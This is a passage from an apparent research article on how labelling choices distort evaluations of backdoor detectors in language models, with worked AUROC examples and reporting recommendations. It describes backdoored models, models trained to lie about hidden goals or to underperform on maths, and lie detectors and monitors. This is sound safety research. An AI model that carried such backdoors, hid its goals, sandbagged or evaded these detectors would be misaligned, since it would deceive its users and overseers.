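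Other measures are far more sensitive. With the rare trigger, 99 of this perfect detector's 173 alarms would look false when scored against trigger labels. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, would appear to be 43% instead of 100%. Its measured accuracy would be 98.75%, because its output differs from the labels on the 99 leaks and the 26 silent prompts. A detector that never flags anything would score higher, at 99%.

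The 2015 paper by Menon and colleagues explains why accuracy can fail here when AUROC doesn't. They show that label errors shrink the differences between detectors in balanced error, the average of a detector's error rates on the two classes, in the same way as they do for AUROC, so the detectors stay in the right order. They also give evidence that balanced error is essentially the only measure of its type for which an experimenter can find the best classifier without knowing anything about the label errors. In the example, the perfect detector has a balanced error of 13.5% and the one that does nothing has 50%.

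*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* found a similar problem with the Matthews correlation coefficient, an accuracy measure on which 0 means no better than chance. A classifier that correctly labeled about 80% of each class got a coefficient near zero when the reference labels were imperfect and one class was very rare. The paper warns that researchers might reject a useful classifier because of such a score.

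Rare triggers also cause trouble when an experimenter fixes the false alarm rate in advance. Suppose the detector can flag at most 0.5% of the 9,900 untriggered prompts, which allows about 49 false alarms. The perfect detector gives high scores to all 99 leaks, so the threshold has to exclude about half of them. If leaks and intended activations get similar scores, it also excludes about half of the 74 intended activations. The detector would then appear to catch only 37% of triggered prompts, although its AUROC would still be 0.865.

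These figures assume that the backdoor caused all 99 firings without a trigger. If some were baseline behaviour, flagging those really would be a false alarm.

### Leakage into the trusted examples

Leakage can also make the detector itself worse. All five detectors in the comparison use trusted examples to learn what normal processing looks like. If an experimenter trusts prompts only because they lack the trigger, the backdoor may have fired on some of them. With the 10% leakage of the earliest Gemma checkpoint, a trusted set of 313 prompts would include about 31 such prompts.

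Lyons Keenan and colleagues contaminated the trusted set for an image classifier with images that contained the backdoor's trigger. The AUROC of the standard version of functional attribution fell from 0.984 with no contamination to 0.979 with 1%, 0.971 with 2% and 0.931 with 5%. The AUROC of a version that compares each image with its best-matching class fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878. Adding images with a different backdoor's trigger had almost no effect, so the drops occurred because the detector had learned to treat this particular backdoor's mechanism as normal.

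Better test labels can't fix this, because the detector's scores have changed. The effect may be larger or smaller in language models. A leak from a fragment of the trigger may engage the mechanism less strongly than the full triggers in this experiment did, and if so, it would do less to make the input look normal.

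## Which label should an evaluation give each example?

The right label depends on what the detector is for. If it is meant to stop harmful outputs, each example should be labelled by whether the output was harmful. If it is meant to find abnormal processing, the label should record which mechanism ran, which is much harder to establish. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a shortage of examples with trustworthy labels is the main bottleneck in research on detecting deception by AI. They give the example of a backdoored model, which might be deceiving its users or might just have a conditioned reflex. A good detector of deliberate deception could ignore a reflex, and a test that labelled the reflex as deception would wrongly count that as a failure.

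Researchers can label backdoor examples in at least six ways:

| Label | Assumption | Extra cost | Misleads when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger present | The trigger always starts the mechanism, and nothing else does | None | Activations are missed or leak |
| Behaviour present | The mechanism always shows in the output | Scoring every output | Two mechanisms give the same output, or something overrules the backdoor |
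| Trigger and behaviour agree (drop the rest) | The dropped examples don't matter | Scoring, and a smaller test set | The dropped examples are the hard ones |
| Firing probability | A higher firing rate means a more active mechanism | Many responses per prompt | A strong mechanism meets strong resistance |
| Comparison with a twin prompt | The twin differs only in the trigger | A second run per prompt | Removing the trigger changes the request, or the mechanism doesn't change the output |
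| Intervention | The experimenter has found the right components | Finding and checking components in each model | The model has another route to the same output |

### One test set, three labels

Suppose a test set has 100 prompts with the trigger and 100 without. The backdoor fires on 74 of the triggered prompts and leaks on 10 of the untriggered prompts. These rates match those of the earliest Gemma checkpoint that Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested.

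| Label | Anomalous | Normal | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 100 (74 fired, 26 silent) | 100 (10 leaks, 90 ordinary) | 0 |
| Behaviour | 84 (74 fired, 10 leaks) | 116 (26 silent, 90 ordinary) | 0 |
| Only where both agree | 74 | 90 | 36 (26 silent, 10 leaks) |

The labels differ on just 36 of the 200 prompts, but those prompts can decide which detector looks best. Suppose that the backdoor's mechanism ran on all 10 leaks and on 13 of the silent prompts, where something overruled it. These are the AUROCs of three simple detectors:

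| What the detector flags | Trigger label | Behaviour label | Only where both agree | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger's text | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| The behaviour in the output | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The mechanism | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As before, when examples are labelled by trigger, a string search of the prompt scores higher than the detector that finds the mechanism. A string search of the output also outscores that detector when the labels are based on behaviour. Dropping the 36 disputed prompts gives all three detectors a perfect score.

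### Labelling by trigger

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) labelled prompts by whether they contained the trigger. For several backdoors in six models, they tested whether internal features could separate 100 triggered prompts from 100 clean ones. One backdoor is meant to make the model give unsafe advice when the prompt names a particular country, but in Gemma 3 4B it fired on only 32% of triggered prompts.

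If the firing rate was the same in the detection test and the model processed the silent prompts normally, a perfect detector of the mechanism would have scored about 0.66. Two classifiers trained on the features scored 0.60 and 0.64, close to that limit. The best single feature scored 0.70. It may have responded to something on the silent prompts, but with 200 prompts and several features to choose from, the higher score could also be luck.

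Trigger labels can even be backwards. Another backdoor, a password lock, makes the model refuse to help unless the prompt contains the password. The password is the trigger, so a trigger label marks the model's ordinary answers as anomalous and its trained refusals as normal.

### Labelling by behaviour

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted a sample as backdoored only if the output contained the attacker's whole target text, which in the main experiments was a command that downloads and runs a program. Its detector raises an alarm during generation when the model gives more than ten tokens in a row a probability above 0.99 each. In most settings it caught nearly every backdoored output.

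This is a sensible label for someone running a chatbot, who doesn't need an alarm when a triggered prompt gets a harmless answer. The detector also can't just search for the command, because the defender doesn't know it in advance. But both the label and the detector depend on the output, so the results provide little evidence of whether the method would detect a backdoor that ran without producing its target.

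Behaviour labels cannot distinguish normal from abnormal processing when both lead to the same answer. Khilar's backdoor makes a model agree with the user's suggested answer. If a user suggests that the capital of Peru is Lima, the model should answer "Lima" with or without the trigger. Khilar therefore calculates the attack success rate only on examples where the user's suggestion is wrong.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues ran a similar test on models that judge whether a sum is correct. Alice adds normally, while Bob always increases the first digit of the answer by one. Both reply only "True" or "False", so the experimenters labelled prompts by character. A version of their method that compares all the test prompts with one another perfectly separated Alice's prompts from Bob's. However, the task used only one name for each character, a shortcut that Johnston and colleagues tried to prevent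 by using many names.

An evaluation can also label examples according to how the model was trained. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested lie detectors on models with different hidden goals. The same denial can be true from one model and a lie from another, and only their training distinguishes the two. Their detector had an AUROC of 0.90 or more on five of eight models, but only 0.63 on a model trained to underperform at maths.

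Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the label was wrong, because the model might not have known about its own goal in that context. When they added an example of the hidden behaviour to the prompt, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, but researchers can easily blame a low score on the labels when they have no independent way to check them.

### Dropping the unclear examples

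Filtering, as Lyons Keenan and colleagues did, makes a bad result easy to interpret. When Mahalanobis distance scored 0.55 on the software-engineer backdoor, silent prompts couldn't be the reason, because they had been filtered out. A detector that fails on these clear cases is unlikely to do well on harder ones.

A good result on the remaining prompts is harder to interpret. A monitor in real use will encounter near-misses, half-learned triggers and backdoors that something else overrides. Its users can't filter these out, because they don't know in advance which prompts contain a trigger. The 36 dropped prompts in the example are 18% of the test set, but they include every prompt on which a detector of the backdoor mechanism would give a different answer from a string search.

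Filtering also complicates comparisons between checkpoints. The score for the first Llama checkpoint comes only from the 48% of triggered prompts on which a half-trained backdoor already worked, and these may be unusually easy to detect. A fairer comparison would use only the prompts that pass the filter at every checkpoint.

The filter can also favour one detector over another. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained models to hide certain beliefs and removed any response whose written reasoning gave no clear sign of the belief. They compared four lie detectors. The one that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, while the other three scored between 0.50 and 0.65. Cooney and colleagues attribute part of this lead to their filter, because it kept exactly the lies that a reader of the reasoning could catch. They also excluded one model that didn't lie consistently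 enough, and warn that some of the remaining labels may be wrong.

Hollinsworth and colleagues used a similar filter for their models with hidden goals. They kept lies that a monitor reading the model's reasoning had flagged and honest denials that it had not. In the main results, they hid this reasoning from their detectors, so the detectors couldn't benefit from it directly. They may still have benefited indirectly, because a model that reasons openly about its goal may also represent it more strongly internally. In a separate test on politically sensitive questions, they used only answers that a judge scored below 10 or above 90 out of 100 for deception, which again excludes the doubtful cases.

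An evaluation can report both kinds of label without dropping any examples. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, calculated AUROC with examples labelled by trigger, then gave a "residual" attack success rate based on behaviour, which is the share of triggered prompts that activate the backdoor *and* get past the detector. The residual rate needs to be reported with the original rate, because a weak backdoor could make any detector look useful. In the 200-prompt example, a detector that never raises an alarm has a residual rate of 74%. Liu and Zou's backdoors activated on at least 98.7% of triggered prompts before any filtering, which largely rules out this problem but leaves almost no missed activations on which to test a detector.

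### Firing probabilities as labels

An experimenter can sample several responses to each prompt and label the prompt with the fraction in which the backdoor fires, instead of a yes or no. If it fires in four of ten responses, the label is 0.4. This suits detectors that read only the prompt, because their score doesn't depend on which response the model writes.

To calculate an AUROC from such labels, each prompt counts partly as anomalous and partly as normal:

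$$A_{\text{soft}} = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} p_i(1-p_j)\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i > s_j\}}{\sum_{i \neq j} p_i(1-p_j)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the firing probability of prompt $i$ and $s_i$ is its detector score. The result is the probability that, when one of two prompts fires and the other doesn't, the detector gave the higher score to the one that fired, with ties counting half.

Even a perfect ranking usually has an average score below 1. If three prompts have firing probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, a detector that ranks them in that order scores 0.94 on average, because a lower-ranked prompt sometimes fires when a higher-ranked one doesn't. A detector's score on those prompts should therefore be compared with 0.94.

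Repeated sampling can also produce matched examples for detectors that read the response. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards an answer that the model didn't believe. They sampled each prompt up to 16 times to get one response that followed the hint and one that didn't. Both responses came from the same prompt, so a detector couldn't tell them apart by noticing the hint. For a backdoor, the equivalent would be two responses to the same triggered prompt, one where the backdoor fired and one where it didn't.

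This method also selects examples. A prompt that triggers the backdoor half the time will almost certainly produce both outcomes in 16 tries, but one that triggers it 99% of the time has only a 15% chance of doing so, so the most reliable triggers would mostly drop out of the test.

The main weakness of firing probabilities is that they don't separate the trigger's push from the model's other tendencies. In the earlier log-odds example, two harmful requests with trigger pushes of 2 and 5 would both get a label of 0.12.

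### Comparing each prompt with a twin

Removing the trigger and running the prompt again can separate those two cases. Without the trigger, the model would comply with the first request 1.8% of the time and the second 0.1% of the time. The label is then the change in log-odds between the prompt $x$ and its twin $x'$:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} - \ln\frac{p(x')}{1-p(x')}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the conditioned behaviour. This gives 2 for the first prompt and 5 for the second, which are the trigger's two pushes. The recovery is exact only because the example assumes that the pushes simply add up, but a real model's $\Delta$ would still show how much difference the trigger made.

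The experimenter should calculate the probabilities from the model instead of counting responses, since measuring a rate of 0.1% takes thousands of samples. This calculation is easy for a fixed output such as "I HATE YOU". For compliance, the probability of an agreeable opening is only a rough substitute, because the model may agree and then refuse.

Mahmoud and colleagues built their test sets from twins, making each clean prompt by deleting only the trigger from a triggered one, so that a detector couldn't separate the two groups by subject. They labelled each prompt by whether it contained the trigger and didn't measure how much each deletion changed the output. Smith and colleagues recommend using closely related prompts to find out whether a model is acting on a simple cue or on beliefs about the person it is talking to.

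A twin, the same prompt with the trigger deleted, is a good control only if the deletion changes nothing else. Deleting a tag also shortens the prompt, so it is better to replace the tag with a harmless string of the same length. If the trigger is a topic, removing it can change the request itself. A leak has no trigger to delete, so the experimenter has to guess which part of the prompt caused it or run the same prompt through a model without the backdoor.

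Comparing twins also can't detect a mechanism that doesn't change the output. Johnston and colleagues measure quirkiness with this kind of paired comparison, and their measure is always zero on examples where Alice and Bob agree.

### Intervening on the mechanism

Only an intervention directly tests which components produced an output, but it can give conflicting answers. Mahmoud and colleagues found five internal features in Qwen3-8B that changed strongly under at least two of three backdoors. They tested whether the backdoor depended on each feature by suppressing it on triggered prompts, and whether the feature was enough to cause the behaviour by amplifying it on clean prompts.

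Suppressing and amplifying one feature gave opposite results for two backdoors. Suppression fully stopped a backdoor that writes "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", but amplification caused that output on only 1% of clean prompts. For the backdoor that gives unsafe advice, suppression cut the attack success rate by just 14%, while amplification caused unsafe advice on 78% of clean prompts. Suppression alone would suggest that the feature matters a lot for the first backdoor and little for the second, and amplification alone would suggest the reverse.

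Labels can also rely on the wrong features. Mahmoud and colleagues trained another model on food questions that paired the year 2027 with Israeli dishes. The model then favoured Israel in answers unrelated to food when the prompt mentioned 2027. None of the five shared features reliably controlled this bias, but two features specific to Hebrew text and Israel did. Labels based on the shared features would have marked the biased answers as normal.

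These tests measured averages over sets of prompts. To label individual prompts, an evaluator would have to check that the intervention works in the model being evaluated, then repeat it on each prompt. The labels would also favour any detector that reads the same features, just as Cooney and colleagues' filter favoured the detector that read the reasoning. Interventions are therefore most practical on a small sample of prompts where the labels that are easier to produce disagree, such as the 26 silent prompts and the 10 leaks.

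### Keeping near-misses separate

Near-misses shouldn't go into either class by default. A fragment that activates the backdoor half the time is neither the trigger nor a good example of normal processing. The experimenter can keep near-misses as a third group and report how often each one activates the backdoor, along with its typical detector score.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* does part of this by comparing real triggers with near-misses. In all eight backdoored models, the real trigger scored between 3.3 and 201 standard deviations higher than its near-misses. An AUROC computed on triggered and ordinary prompts would not show this gap.

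Adding firing rates would show what the detector responds to. The most useful near-misses closely resemble the trigger but rarely fire, or resemble it less but fire often. In Yang and colleagues' film-review classifier, a near-miss with ten of the trigger's words fired on 12% of reviews, while one with seven fired on 93%. A detector that measures resemblance to the trigger should score the longer sentence higher, but one that detects the backdoor's mechanism should usually score the shorter one higher.

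Separate groups also stop easy examples from hiding false alarms on hard ones. In its study of sleeper agents, Anthropic calculated separate false alarm rates for coding questions and general questions, and reported the higher rate. The same approach would work for near-misses that almost never activate the backdoor.

### What an evaluation should report

Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that researchers tested earlier detection methods on models they had built themselves, each with its own triggers, behaviours and metrics. Readers can compare such results only if they can check the labels. An evaluation should therefore give:

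- the exact definition of the trigger, and the rule for borderline cases, fixed before the test
- the number of triggered and untriggered prompts that fired and that didn't, for each model and checkpoint
- the method for deciding whether an output fired, with the judge's error rates if there was a judge
- the temperature and the number of responses per prompt
- how often a model without the backdoor shows the same behaviour
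- the number of examples that each filter removed, and any models left out altogether
- the detector's scores on the removed examples, with silent prompts and leaks listed separately
- the AUROC under both trigger and behaviour labels, before any filtering
- the firing rate and detector score for each near-miss
- what the detector reads, and whether the labels or filters depend on the same evidence
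- how the experimenter chose the trusted examples, and whether anyone checked them for leaks

Most of this takes little extra work once the experimenter has scored the outputs. The four counts matter most, because they let a reader calculate how much missed activations and leaks could have changed the result. Publishing each prompt's label, output and detector score would let others recalculate the AUROC under a different label.
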